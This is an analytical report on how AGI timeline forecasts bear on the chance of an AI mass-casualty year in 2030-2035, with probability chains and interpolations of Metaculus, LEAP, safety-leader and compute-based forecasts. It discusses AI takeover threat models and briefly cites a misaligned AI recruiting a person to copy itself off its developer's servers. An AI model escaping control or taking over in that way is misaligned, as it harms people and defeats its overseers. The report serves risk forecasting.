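# How AGI timeline forecasts shift the probability of an AI mass-casualty year between 2030 and 2035

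## The event, the time windows and the chain of probabilities

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches people across most cognitive work. Forecasts of when it will arrive, called AI timelines, come from surveys of researchers, forecasting websites, models of computing power and written scenarios. In *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a review for the research organisation RAND, Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026) found that surveys, prediction markets and computing models had all moved towards earlier dates over about five years.

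People are interested in AGI timelines partly because they worry about misaligned AI, which pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend and would reject. A capable enough misaligned AI might gain control that humans cannot reverse, which researchers call a takeover, and a great many people might die. A timeline gives only the date when this could begin. To estimate the probability of mass death between 2030 and 2035, a forecaster also has to estimate how likely the AI is to be misaligned and take over, whether a takeover would kill on that scale, and how long that would take.

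### What counts as a mass-casualty year

A mass-casualty year is a twelve-month period in which the actions of a misaligned AI cause the deaths of at least 1% of the people alive, beyond ordinary mortality. The world had about 8.3 billion people in July 2026, according to *The Changing Global Population Landscape* (2026), a briefing from the Japanese government research centre JIRCAS, so 1% is about 83 million. The U.S. Census Bureau's *World Population Day* (2026) gives 8.2 billion for the same month and projects 9 billion by 2039, which would make 1% roughly 86 million in the early 2030s. This report uses 83 million for every year because these differences are tiny compared with the uncertainty in any forecast of AI.

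The words "beyond ordinary mortality" matter because ordinary deaths alone would take the world three quarters of the way to the threshold in a normal year. *How many people die and how many are born each year?* (Ritchie and Mathieu, 2023, since updated) gives 63 million deaths for 2025, almost 0.8% of the population.

Demographers handle this by measuring excess mortality, which is the number of deaths reported in a period minus the number expected without the crisis. A mass-casualty year at today's population would therefore have about 146 million total deaths, more than twice the normal number. Our World in Data's *Excess mortality during the Coronavirus pandemic (COVID-19)* explains why the site stopped using a flat average of the previous five years as the expected number. Populations grow and age, so expected deaths rise from year to year, and a flat average would count some of that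 rise as part of the crisis.

Excess mortality also includes indirect deaths, such as those of patients whom an overwhelmed hospital could not treat. These should count, because if an AI disabled power grids and people starved as a result, its actions would have caused those deaths as surely as a weapon would. But the excess figure doesn't show what caused the deaths. A war between states in the same year would raise it too, and someone would have to separate the war deaths from those the AI caused.

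Our World in Data's *Peak global population and other key findings* (2024) puts deaths in 2020, the first year of COVID-19, about 5 million above those of 2019, with an additional 10 million in 2021. Even if the two figures are added together, the excess in 2021 was less than 0.2% of the world's population. The 1918 influenza is a closer match. The estimates in Our World in Data's *The Spanish flu* (2020) range from 17.4 million deaths, just under 1% of the people then alive, to 100 million, or 5.4%. Mortality peaked in 1918, but the pandemic did not wane until late 1920, so no single year reached 1% on the low estimate, but at least one did on the high estimate. Researchers still disagree about the death toll a century later, and they could disagree in the same way about whether an AI catastrophe near the threshold had crossed it.

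Because of the twelve-month limit, a takeover that killed 83 million people evenly over ten years would not produce a mass-casualty year.

### Why misuse does not count

The definition requires a misaligned AI. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), a Google DeepMind paper, sorts severe harms from AI partly by which actor, if any, has bad intent. In misuse, a person instructs the system to cause harm, against the developer's wishes, while in misalignment the system knowingly causes harm that the developer did not intend. The paper's other two categories are mistakes, where the system does not know that its outputs will cause harm, and structural risks, which arise among many people, organisations and AI systems with no single one at fault. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) similarly classifies loss of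 control as a malfunction, separate from malicious use.

Only deaths caused by misaligned AI count toward a mass-casualty year as defined above. If a terrorist group gets an obedient AI to help design a pathogen, or a government orders one to fight a war, the resulting deaths do not count, however many there are. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026), in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, point out that misuse may begin with a system working exactly as intended, so evidence about whether AI systems have the right goals has little bearing on the risk of misuse.

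Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) argue in *Misalignment or misuse?* that misalignment and misuse are both catastrophic risks, and that reducing the first can increase the second. Many current alignment techniques, they argue, plausibly make catastrophic misuse more likely, because a system that reliably follows instructions can also follow harmful ones. A single figure for "AI catastrophe" would therefore combine two quantities that can move in opposite directions. The risks also differ in timing, since a malicious person needs only a helpful tool and may have one years before any AI could act against everyone's wishes.

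Real cases can involve both a misaligned AI and a malicious person. Shah and colleagues give the example of a misaligned AI that recruits such a person to help it copy itself out of its developer's computers. A sensible rule is to ask whose goal started the events, and to count the deaths if the AI was using the person.

### Windows and probabilities over dates

There are three time windows. The first ends on 31 December 2029. The second, the 2030–2035 window, runs from 1 January 2030 to 31 December 2034, the five years between the deadlines "before 2030" and "before 2035". The third starts on 1 January 2035. Some people would include the calendar year 2035 in "2030–2035", which would add a sixth year and, if the risk were the same every year, increase the total by a fifth. An event that straddles a boundary belongs to the window in which its twelve-month death toll passes 1%.

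A forecaster who is unsure when something will happen can spread a total probability of 100% over the possible dates. The result is called a probability distribution, or a timeline distribution if the event is an AI milestone. Here is an invented example.

| Year | Chance of arrival in that year | Chance of arrival by the end of that year |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 5% | 5% |
| 2028 | 20% | 25% |
| 2029 | 15% | 40% |
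| 2030 | 10% | 50% |
| 2031 | 8% | 58% |
| 2032 | 7% | 65% |
| 2033 | 5% | 70% |
| 2034 | 5% | 75% |
| 2035 or later, or never | 25% | |

The right-hand column shows the cumulative probability F(t), the chance that the milestone has arrived by date t. Its quartiles are the dates at which it reaches 25%, 50% and 75%, here the ends of 2028, 2030 and 2034. The middle quartile is the median, the date by which arrival is as likely as not. The mode, the single most likely year, is 2028, so somebody who says "2028 is my most likely year" and somebody who says "my median is 2030" may hold the same view.

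The gap between mode and median is typical of AI forecasts, because they have a long tail. Arrival cannot come earlier than today, but it can come many decades late or not at all. An old survey shows what the tail does to averages. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts for the years by which they saw a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of machines that could do most human jobs as well as a typical person. Respondents could also tick "never". For the 50% question the middle answer was 2040, while the mean was 2081, because a few people named very distant years. (The word "median" does two jobs in such a survey. Each respondent's 50% year is the median of that person's own distribution, and 2040 is the median across respondents.)

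Forecasters with the same median can assign very different probabilities to the same window. In the table, 35% of the probability falls in 2030–2035, but another forecaster with the same median could have put 10% or 90% there.

### The chain

For a mass-casualty year to happen, several things have to happen in order. A capable enough AI has to arrive. It has to be misaligned and take over. The takeover has to involve killing at least 1% of people within twelve months. And this has to come some length of time after the AI's arrival. Multiplying the probabilities of these steps, and adding up over all the years in which the AI might have arrived, gives the probability for any given year y:

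P(year y) = sum over arrival years t of f(t) × m(t) × q × g(y − t)

- f(t) is the chance that a capable enough AI first arrives in year t. It is the middle column of a table like the one above, for the right milestone.
- m(t) is the chance that, if it arrives in year t, it is misaligned and takes over.
- q is the chance that a takeover includes a mass-casualty year.
- g(y − t) is the chance that, if there is such a year, it comes y − t years after arrival. The values of g over all possible delays add up to 1.

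The sum is needed because AI that arrives in different years can kill in the same year. The probability for 2031, for example, counts both the case where AI arrives in 2029 and kills two years later and the case where it arrives in 2030 and kills one year later. Adding P for 2030 through 2034 gives the probability for the window. Dividing that by the total over all years gives the window's risk share.

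Each factor is conditional on the ones before it. This is easy to get wrong with q, because AI loss of control does not necessarily cause deaths. *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines loss of control as AI operating outside anyone's control, with control extremely costly or impossible to regain. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026), which adopts this definition, notes that even a permanent loss will not always lead to extinction or catastrophe. Everyday usage is looser. In an exchange that the newsletter writer Zvi Mowshowitz reprinted in November 2026, an OpenAI employee who posts as "roon" complained that some people say humanity will lose control when they mean that everyone will die, and others when they mean something as mild as gradual disempowerment. A takeover forecast combines f and m, so it must be multiplied by q to give a probability of deaths.

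A forecaster from the group Samotsvety used a shorter chain of the same kind to estimate the chance that AI would cause more than a million deaths in any one of the next ten years. The forecaster gave superintelligence (AI much better than the best humans at virtually all cognitive tasks) a 40% chance of arriving in that time, and put the chance of that many deaths at 70% if it arrived and 20% if it did not. The overall probability is therefore 0.4 × 0.7 + 0.6 × 0.2, or 40%. Neither the 70% nor the 20% can be used for m × q, because the forecaster included deaths from misuse and AI-powered wars and set a threshold about one eightieth of 83 million.

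Sienicki and Sienicki raise a fair objection to formulas like this, warning that multiplying a standard list of factors hides how differently the various routes to catastrophe work. They decline to put a probability on any of the routes, and they require a separate argument for every link in a causal chain, since evidence for one link does not establish the next. The formula meets the objection only because it covers a single route. It leaves out, for instance, a misaligned AI that kills 100 million people in a failed takeover attempt, which would be a mass-casualty year by the definition and would need its own term.

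It also simplifies by using the same q and g for every arrival year, although ten more years of preparation might make mass killing harder and slower. The first capable AI may be harmless and a later one harmful, so m(t) has to cover later systems too, and g has to include the wait for a harmful one.

### Three questions that sound alike

The probability of an event by 2035 differs from its probability in 2030–2035, and both differ from its probability in 2030–2035 if it has not happened before 2030. In the invented table, the milestone has a 75% chance of arriving before 2035 and a 40% chance of arriving before 2030, so the chance that it arrives inside the window is 35%. If it has not arrived when 2030 begins, that chance rises to 58%, which is 35% divided by the 60% chance that it would not arrive before 2030.

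The same arithmetic applies to mass-casualty years, but the last step changes the result much less when the early probability is small. Suppose the chance of such a year is 2% before 2030 and 6% inside the window. The chance is then 8% by 2035, and 6.1% for the window if the world reaches 2030 without one. By January 2030, people would also know whether a capable AI had arrived, which could change the estimate far more than the absence of a catastrophe.

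Most published forecasts give the probability that an event happens by a certain date. The probability inside the window is the "before 2035" figure minus the "before 2030" figure, and both must describe the same event. If AI arrives sooner and nothing else changes, the probability of the event by 2035 cannot fall, but the probability inside the window can, because some of the risk moves into the years before 2030.

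### When AGI is the wrong milestone

The formula uses the date when an AI becomes capable enough to take over. Forecasters mostly give a date for what they call AGI, which Sarma and colleagues describe as a family of related concepts rather than one threshold. The choice of concept can change the forecast by decades. They cite a 2023 survey of AI researchers in which the median date was 2047 for machines that outperform people at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour.

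AGI may arrive before AI is dangerous by itself. Under an economic definition, a system could count as AGI because it does most paid work well, even if it can't form and pursue its own goals. It might also exist only inside the company that built it, with little access to the outside world. Sienicki and Sienicki list autonomy, access, persistence and strategic competence alongside capability among the conditions for an AI to become dangerous by itself, and a test of cognitive skill measures few of these.

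AGI may also arrive too late to mark the start of the risk. Sarma and colleagues note that dangerous abilities in hacking, biology and persuasion may appear before AGI under any definition. An AI that was excellent at these and at AI research, but poor at plumbing or managing a restaurant, could fail a broad test of general intelligence and still be the system that matters for this risk.

Mowshowitz separates five dates: when an AI system has a given capability, when it has taken over AI research, when human decisions can no longer change the outcome, when the takeover is visible, and when everyone is dead. In the formula, f covers the first date and g covers the delay from then to the mass-casualty year, which could come before or after the takeover is visible. If a forecaster's AGI would arrive two years before an AI able to take over, either moving f two years later or making every delay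 in g two years longer corrects for the gap, but doing both would count the gap twice.

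## Reading arrival dates from community and expert forecasts

The first factor in the chain, f(t), is the chance that a capable enough AI arrives in year t. Forecasters rarely publish it year by year. They usually publish a median, perhaps with the other two quartiles, so anyone who wants the probability for a range of years has to estimate the rest of the distribution. The public forecasting website Metaculus had a median of 2030 for AGI in mid-2026. An expert panel gave 2050 that spring, and a group of AI safety leaders gave 2033 in February.

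### Metaculus and its two questions

Anyone can enter a distribution over possible dates on Metaculus, and the site combines the entries into one community forecast. According to The Decoder's spring 2023 article *Forecasting community Metaculus predicts human-like AI by 2026*, the site also scores people for accuracy, which gives them a reason to update their forecasts.

Metaculus runs two questions on the arrival of AGI. The easier one is about "weakly general" AI. Under the original wording, in Metaculus' *When will the first Artificial General Intelligence system be devised, tested*, a single system has to do four things that a typical college graduate could do easily:

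- pass a Turing test, in which judges converse with it and try to tell it from a human, at the standard of a contest called the Loebner Silver Prize;
- score at least 90% on Winograd problems, which depend on working out what a pronoun refers to;
- match the 75th percentile of human students on the mathematics section of the SAT, an American university entrance exam, after training on fewer than ten SAT papers;
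- explore all 24 rooms of the video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play.

The arrival date is the day someone publicly describes a system that meets these conditions. A demonstration or a credible statement from the developers is enough. If people dispute whether the system qualifies, the question's author and two AI experts vote.

The harder question is about "general" AI and has conditions that only some humans could meet. The system must pass a two-hour Turing test in which judges can send text, images and audio and are told to ask difficult questions, according to *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested*, a copy of the question on another forecasting site. According to Longterm Wiki, a reference site on AI risk, the system must also be able to assemble a 1:8 scale model of a Ferrari racing car, or something equivalent. It must also average 90%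 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, with no subject below 75%, and solve 90% of the programming problems in the APPS set at the first attempt.

These conditions are a poor match for the first factor in the chain, because a system could meet them all without being able to take over, or could be able to take over but fail to build the model car. We also don't know how many forecasters have read the conditions. Those who haven't are presumably giving dates for their own idea of AGI.

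In mid-2026 (between 15 May and 26 July), the Metaculus community forecast for the arrival of weakly general AI had a median of 3 September 2027, with lower and upper quartiles of 23 September 2026 and 1 November 2029. About 1,800 people had contributed. The forecast for general AI, from about 1,900 people, had a median of 8 November 2030, with quartiles of 26 March 2028 and October 2036. On a related question, forecasters put the median gap between weak AGI and superintelligence at 28.1 months.

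### From quartiles to windows

The quartiles give three points on the cumulative curve F(t). The simplest way to fill in the rest is to draw straight lines between them.

1. The date 1 January 2030 falls between the first quartile and the median. Those are 957 days apart, and 646 of the days come before 2030, which is 67.5% of the way. So F = 25% + 0.675 × 25% = 41.9%.
2. The date 1 January 2035 falls between the median and the third quartile. Counting to 1 October 2036, those are 2,154 days apart, and 1,515 of the days come before 2035, which is 70.3% of the way. So F = 50% + 0.703 × 25% = 67.6%.
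3. The difference is the probability for the 2030–2035 window, 25.7%. The remaining 32.4% belongs to later dates or to "never".

In round numbers, general AI has a 42% chance of arriving before 2030, a 26% chance of arriving from 2030 through 2034, and a 32% chance of arriving later or never. Including 2035 in the middle period would raise its probability to 30%.

A straight line spreads the probability evenly between quartiles, so the chance per year drops abruptly from 9.5% to 4.2% on 8 November 2030. That drop is unrealistic, but smoother curves give nearly the same answer. Assuming that, between quartiles, an AI that has not yet arrived has the same chance of arriving each month gives 43%, 26% and 31%. A lognormal curve, in which the logarithm of the waiting time follows a bell curve, gives 44%, 26% and 30% if the wait starts on 1 July 2026 and each side of the median has its own spread.

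The quartiles alone guarantee only that F is between 25% and 50% at the start of 2030 and between 50% and 75% at the start of 2035, so the window could contain anywhere from almost nothing to 50% of the probability. Under the mild assumption that no date is more likely than any earlier one, the window must contain between 21% and 33%.

For weakly general AI, the third quartile falls before 2030, so at least 75% of the probability is before 2030 and at most 25% is later. The remainder can't be reliably divided among later periods because the published dates stop at the third quartile.

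### The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) surveys the same people repeatedly. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes 339 experts: 76 computer scientists, 76 people from the AI industry, 68 economists and 119 policy specialists. The panel also has 60 "superforecasters", people with an excellent record in earlier forecasting tournaments, and about 1,400 members of the public.

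The organisers sought prominent people, such as the most-cited AI researchers and staff who had worked on leading models. Of the roughly 4,000 people on their lists, 280 completed at least one survey. Most of the other experts joined through recommendations. With so few taking part, those who did could easily differ from those who did not. Of the people who answered the first survey, 28% had ties to effective altruism, a movement with a strong interest in AI risk, compared with 14% of those invited. Employees of the top AI laboratories made up 8% of respondents and 18% of invitees. When Murphy and colleagues reweighted the answers to match the invited group, the results barely changed.

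The panel also pays forecasters for accuracy on questions that resolve soon, using scoring rules under which they do best by reporting what they believe. Paying for accuracy is a considerable improvement on paying a flat fee or nothing, though it can do little to improve forecasts about 2050. Experts spent a median of 44 minutes on each survey.

The panel's eighth survey, Wave 8, ran from 20 April to 11 May 2026. For this survey, Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) defines AGI as a commercially available system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation. The system must cost no more than five times as much to run as the human labour. The institute asked how likely it was that, before 2100, more than half the panel would agree that such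 a system exists, and in what year this would happen if it did. The median expert gave a probability of 80%. The quartiles for the year were 2039, 2050 and 2065.

The 2050 median, which newspapers and blogs would naturally quote, assumes that AGI arrives this century. Multiplying each conditional probability by 0.8, the probability of that assumption, gives an unconditional 20% chance of AGI by 2039, 40% by 2050 and 60% by 2065, with a median of about 2058.

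Both window boundaries come before the first quartile, so all that can be inferred from the published figures is that the probability of arrival before 2035 is at most 20%. A straight line from zero on 1 May 2026 to 20% in the middle of 2039 gives 6% before 2030 and 8% in 2030–2035, leaving 87% for later or never. A lognormal curve through the first two quartiles rises much more slowly at first and gives 1% before 2030, 9% in 2030–2035 and 90% for later or never. The choice of method hardly affects the probability for 2030–2035 but changes the probability before 2030 by a factor of about four.

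One reason to think the early figures should be somewhat higher is that the institute normally reports the median of the experts' answers for each quartile, which hides how much they disagree. Murphy and colleagues found that in the first three surveys, about half of the total variation in forecasts came from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty. Pooling all the experts' distributions would produce a wider curve, with more probability at both ends.

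Second, the question is about when the panel recognises AGI. Panellists might take a year or two to agree, and a system that existed only inside a company would not count, although it could be dangerous.

Questions about what a panel will say can also confuse people. In the first survey, the institute asked what percentage of panellists in 2030 would choose a "rapid progress" scenario as the best description of the world. It at first reported the average answer, 23%, as a probability. A predicted share of votes isn't a probability, just as a forecast that a candidate will win 55% of the vote doesn't mean the candidate has a 55% chance of winning. In *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, titotal argued that respondents had probably misread the question too. The institute corrected the wording in its report and in its announcement, *Introducing LEAP*. The Wave 8 question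 asks for a probability, so it avoids this error.

So far, the panel has expected AI to improve too slowly. In 2025 the median expert thought AI would score 75% by 2030 on FrontierMath, a benchmark of problems that might take a mathematics PhD student several days. *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) reports that AI had reached 94% by September 2026. The median expert also gave a 60% chance that AI would solve, or substantially help to solve, one of the Millennium Prize Problems in mathematics by 2040. In September 2026 OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one of them, found by its AI agents. In Wave 8, experts predicted that by the end of the year AI would succeed 80% of the time on software tasks that take a human expert 3.4 hours. Before the survey had closed, the evaluation organisation METR measured a model at 3.1 hours.

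Todd is a panel member who argued in 2025 that AGI by 2030 was a serious possibility, so he is not neutral, but the benchmark results are easy to check. He also notes that most forecasters were right to expect no large effect on GDP or employment by now. The panel has therefore underestimated how quickly AI's capabilities would improve, but has been more accurate about its economic effects. The Wave 8 definition is mostly about capabilities, which suggests that 2050 is too late. Nobody knows by how many years, because it is unclear how passing a benchmark four years early translates into a date for outperforming professionals in every office job.

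### The survey of AI safety leaders

In February 2026 the organisers of the Summit on Existential Security, a small meeting for people who lead work on threats to humanity's survival, surveyed attendees. Fifty-nine agreed to let the organisers publish their answers. The survey defined AGI as AI that can fully automate more than 90% of the roles in the 2025 economy, better and more cheaply than human workers. It counted AGI as having arrived once it could be built, whether or not employers had adopted it.

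The median respondent gave 2033 as the year with a 50% chance of AGI. Half of the respondents gave a year between 2031 and 2036, and the full range was 2027 to 2045. Forty-eight people also gave a year for a 25% chance, with a median of 2030. (Those with earlier dates tended to see a somewhat higher risk of extinction or permanent disempowerment.)

The organisers reported that 22% of respondents gave AGI at least a 50% chance of arriving by 2030, and 73% did so for 2035. These percentages are shares of respondents, though they look like probabilities that AGI will arrive within a given window. Someone whose 50% year is 2034 counts towards the 73% but still sees nearly a 50% chance that AGI will arrive after 2034.

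The two medians are a better basis. If they mean a 25% chance of arrival by mid-2030 and a 50% chance by mid-2033, a straight line from zero in mid-February 2026 gives a 22% chance of arrival before 2030. There is no third quartile, so the line has to continue past mid-2033 at the same rate, 25 percentage points in three years. It reaches 62.5% by the start of 2035, which leaves 40% for 2030 through 2034 and 38% for later or never. A lognormal curve gives 20%, 39% and 41% for the same three outcomes.

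The main objection to the survey is its sample. People who think AGI is a long way off are less likely to make AI safety their career, and those who work on the present-day harms of AI often call themselves AI ethicists and don't go to meetings about existential risk. One critic estimated that the people invited represent perhaps 30% of thinking about AI safety and existential risk. Another thought the meeting was too large for its average to reflect the views of the field's real leaders, and said such a meeting could easily leave out groups such as academic machine-learning researchers and campaigners for a pause in AI development.

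Critics also complained that the organisers had circulated memos arguing for certain priorities before polling the attendees. The organisers replied that many people had probably answered before reading them. The disputed memos argued for more work on humans using AI to seize power, so they would have affected answers about dates less than answers about spending.

The selection of attendees affects the dates, so the survey is good evidence of what this community believes but weak evidence that AI researchers in general would say 2033.

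### Why the medians are so far apart

Definitions explain part of the gap. At the same point in time, largely the same Metaculus community put general AI 38 months later than weakly general AI, so a change of definition alone can evidently move a median by about three years.

But differences in definition can't explain why the expert panel's date is 17 years later than the safety leaders'. The safety leaders had to include most physical work, which the panel's definition leaves out. Several of them said this made their dates later, and one estimated the difference at one to three years. The panel's definition is stricter in other ways, since it requires success in every non-physical occupation, a commercial product and a majority vote. Still, someone who expected machines to be able to do 90% of all jobs by 2033 would be unlikely to expect them to take another 17 years to meet those requirements.

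The difference must come mostly from who answered. Profession seems to matter little. Murphy and colleagues compared computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists and found hardly more differences than chance would produce. Forecasting skill doesn't explain it either, because the superforecasters' median in Wave 8 was 2047, only three years before the experts'. Unlike the other groups, the safety leaders chose their careers partly because they expected powerful AI soon. They may also have followed the evidence more closely than most economists, so this self-selection doesn't prove them wrong.

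The two groups also answered different questions. The panel's date of 2050 assumes that AGI arrives before 2100, whereas the safety leaders gave the year by which they saw a 50% chance of AGI, without that assumption. The panel's comparable figure is about 2058, so the gap between the groups is about 25 years.

Sarma and colleagues list framing, selection bias and anchoring, which means staying too close to a number one has just seen, as weaknesses of expert surveys. LEAP shows its panellists past figures. It told them that AI assisted 2% of American work hours, which later research revised to about 4%. Their median forecast for 2030 was 18%, and it might have been higher if they had started from the revised figure.

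The last cause is timing. Sarma and colleagues see an advantage in LEAP because surveying the same panel repeatedly helps separate changes of opinion from changes in who is answering. Between summer 2025 and spring 2026, experts who answered both times raised their average rating of AI's likely impact by 2040 from 7.86 to 8.06 on a ten-level scale. Superforecasters went from 7.50 to 7.89. These changes are small, given that AI passed several of the panel's forecasts years early during that period.

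The safety leaders answered in February 2026 and the panel in April and May, and the Metaculus figures are from July at the latest. All three predate METR's November 2026 report on the pace of AI development at Anthropic. After it came out, several prominent forecasters moved their dates sharply earlier, as Zvi Mowshowitz describes in *Quickly, There's No Time*.

### How far the Metaculus median has moved

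In early 2020 the Metaculus median for weakly general AI was about 2050. It was October 2042 in spring 2022 and January 2026 a year later, according to The Decoder. Over that last year the median for general AI fell from mid-2057 to October 2031. Large improvements in language models probably explain most of the change, but the early figures also came from very few people. The question on weakly general AI grew from about 20 forecasters to 747.

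The question was still open in the summer of 2026, months after the median forecast of January 2026. One late arrival does not discredit a median, since events should come after the median half the time. The delay is also weak evidence about AI, because the question can't resolve until somebody trains a model on fewer than ten SAT papers or declares that theirs would pass.

The median forecast arrival date for general AI has moved back and forth since 2023. On Metaculus' question *When will the first general AI system be devised, tested* (2020), the median was April 2030 in early 2025, July 2032 that summer, and June 2033 by the end of October. Copies of the page on Longterm Wiki show April 2033 in late February 2026 and September 2032 in mid-March. A few months later the median was November 2030. Straight-line interpolation gives the following probabilities for the four dates with complete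 quartiles (rows may not add up to 100% because of rounding).

| Date of forecast | Quartiles | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Early 2025 | Oct 2026, Apr 2030, Apr 2038 | 48% | 17% | 35% |
| Summer 2025 | Nov 2027, Jul 2032, Dec 2041 | 36% | 20% | 43% |
| End of October 2025 | Oct 2028, Jun 2033, Jun 2045 | 32% | 22% | 47% |
| Mid-2026 | Mar 2028, Nov 2030, Oct 2036 | 42% | 26% | 32% |

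The median arrival dates in the early-2025 and mid-2026 forecasts are only seven months apart, but the probability of arrival between 2030 and 2035 rises from 17% to 26%. In the early-2025 forecast, the chance of arrival was 25% before mid-October 2026 and 25% after April 2038. By mid-2026, many of those early dates had passed without AGI, and forecasters had shifted probability from the late dates to earlier ones, so more of the total fell between 2030 and 2035.

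The community's opinion also changed, even though the medians are similar. A forecast should move later as time passes without an arrival, because the probability assigned to expired dates shifts to later ones. If the early-2025 forecasters had learned only that general AI had not arrived by July 2026, their median would have moved to about mid-2033. The actual median was nearly three years earlier, so the community had become considerably more confident of an early arrival.

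A figure that went from 48% to 32% to 42% within about eighteen months could easily move another ten points, far more than the one or two points that depend on the shape of the curve. The window's share has been steadier, between 17% and 26%, but partly by coincidence, because probability has entered the window from one side while leaving from the other.

### The three forecasts by window

All interpolation in the table is linear. Each row describes a different kind of AI, so an average of the rows would not correspond to any single event. The rows work better as three alternative versions of f(t).

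| Forecast | What has to arrive | Median | Before 2030 | 2030–2035 | Later or never |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Metaculus, general AI, mid-2026 | One system that passes a two-hour Turing test, two benchmarks and a robotics task | November 2030 | 42% | 26% | 32% |
| AI safety leaders, February 2026 | AI able to automate over 90% of roles in the 2025 economy, including physical ones | 2033 | 22% | 40% | 38% |
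| LEAP experts, April–May 2026 | A commercial system that most panellists agree outperforms top professionals in all non-physical occupations | About 2058 (2050 if it arrives before 2100) | 6% | 8% | 87% |

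## Reading arrival dates from compute-based models

Forecasters can also calculate an arrival date from trends in computing power. They estimate how much computation it would take to train a certain kind of AI, and then when someone will have that much. This takes as much guesswork as answering a survey, but the guesses are all written down, so anyone who thinks one of them is wrong can change it and see how far the date moves.

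### From computation to a date

Developers train an AI model by running an enormous number of arithmetic operations on specialised chips. Researchers count these in FLOP (floating-point operations) and call the total the model's training compute. A compute-based forecast has four parts:

1. The requirement is the amount of training compute that the milestone would take with today's methods.
2. The supply of hardware depends on how much developers spend and how many operations a dollar buys.
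3. Algorithmic progress reduces the training compute needed to reach the same capability, through better algorithms or better data, as Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* explains. Multiplying the hardware supply by this saving gives effective compute.
4. The milestone arrives in the year when effective compute reaches the requirement.

Suppose, as an invented example, that the milestone needs a million times the effective compute available at the start of 2027. Spending on the largest training run doubles every year, and each year a dollar buys 1.3 times as many operations as the year before, so training compute grows 2.6-fold a year. Better algorithms make each operation five times as effective each year. Effective compute therefore grows 13-fold a year (2.6 × 5) and reaches a million times its starting level after 5.4 years, in May 2032.

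Nobody knows the requirement this precisely, so modellers use a probability distribution for it. Suppose the requirement could be anything from the current level to ten billion times more, with a 10% chance for each of the ten orders of magnitude (factors of ten) in between. Growth of 13-fold a year crosses 1.11 orders of magnitude annually, so the milestone has an 11% chance of arriving in each year. That gives a 33% chance of arrival before 2030, 56% in the 2030–2035 window and 11% later.

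In general, the chance that AGI arrives in a given year is the probability that the compute it requires lies within the orders of magnitude crossed that year. If compute growth slows, the yearly chance falls.

### Biological anchors

The oldest versions of this method used the human brain to estimate the computing power needed for AGI. According to *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025), Hans Moravec compared computers with the brain's operations per second and predicted in 1988 that AGI would arrive in 2010, then in 1999 moved the date to 2040. Ray Kurzweil and Shane Legg used the same method in about 2000 and predicted that AGI would arrive in the late 2020s.

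In 2020 Ajeya Cotra, a researcher at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, asked instead how much computation it would take to train something like a brain. Cotra used six estimates, called biological anchors:

- The lifetime anchor is the computation that a brain performs while a person grows up. At 10^15 operations per second for a billion seconds, or about 32 years, this is 10^24 FLOP.
- The evolution anchor is the computation that all nervous systems performed over the whole of evolution, about 10^41 FLOP.
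- Three neural-network anchors assume a network that does about as much computation per second as a brain. They differ in how long the network has to act before it gets feedback on how well it did.
- The genome anchor assumes a network with about as many adjustable numbers as the human genome has bytes.

Cotra put most weight on the neural-network anchors and added forecasts of spending, chip prices and algorithmic progress. This gave a median of about 2050 for AI that would change the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. In 2022 Cotra moved the median to about 2040, partly because AI that could speed up AI research would be enough to cause such a change.

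The lifetime anchor now looks too low. *Slowdown After 2028* reports that OpenAI trained GPT-4 in 2022 with about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. That is twenty times the anchor, and GPT-4 was plainly not AGI. The evolution anchor remains far out of reach. Epoch AI's *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks* compared frontier models and found that developers need about six times less training compute each year to reach the same capability. At that rate, a training run of 10^26 FLOP in 2026 is equivalent to about 5 × 10^30 FLOP with 2020 methods. This is within the broad range of the middle anchors, so the evidence so far doesn't show that they were wrong.

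However, progress has been faster than these models assumed. Tom Davidson's Full Takeoff Model took its compute requirement from Cotra's work and added the effect of AI doing AI research. Its original estimate for AGI was 2040. Compute and algorithms have improved faster than Davidson expected, and with updated figures the same model gives medians in the late 2020s or early 2030s.

The main weakness of biological anchors is that they span 17 orders of magnitude. Even growing 13-fold a year, effective compute would take 15 years to get from the lowest anchor to the highest, so the arrival date depends almost entirely on the weight given to each anchor.

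### The AI Futures Model

The AI Futures Project, the research group behind the scenario *AI 2027*, estimates the compute requirement from the recent progress of AI systems instead of from the brain. It published its AI Futures Model in December 2025 and revised it in August 2026. The model tracks effective compute, meaning the training compute a developer would need to match a given AI using present-day methods. It divides a company's compute among training new models, running experiments and running AI coders.

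The first milestone is the Automated Coder, an AI so useful that the leading company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The second is an AI that makes human AI researchers obsolete, the third is one at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, and the last is superintelligence. In the model, a superintelligence is twice as far above the best humans as they are above the median professional.

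An AI able to take over is probably closer to the last two milestones than to the Automated Coder, so the Automated Coder's date is too early to use as f(t) without correction.

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) says its forecasts assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. A forecaster who expects governments or companies to slow it down would need a later f(t). The update also describes three ways to find the effective compute that an Automated Coder requires.

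**Time horizon.** The original method uses METR's measure of the length of software tasks that AI can complete, counted in the time a human expert would take. This horizon doubled about every seven months between 2019 and 2025. It is hard to know how long the horizon has to be. In a discussion on the AI Futures Project's blog, Lifland estimated about 125 years of work, while one reader thought a month might be enough. If METR's spring 2026 figure of 3.1 hours, at 80% reliability, doubled every seven months, it would reach a working month in autumn 2029 and 125 working years in late 2035. This disagreement alone can therefore move the date from before the 2030–2035 window to the end of it.

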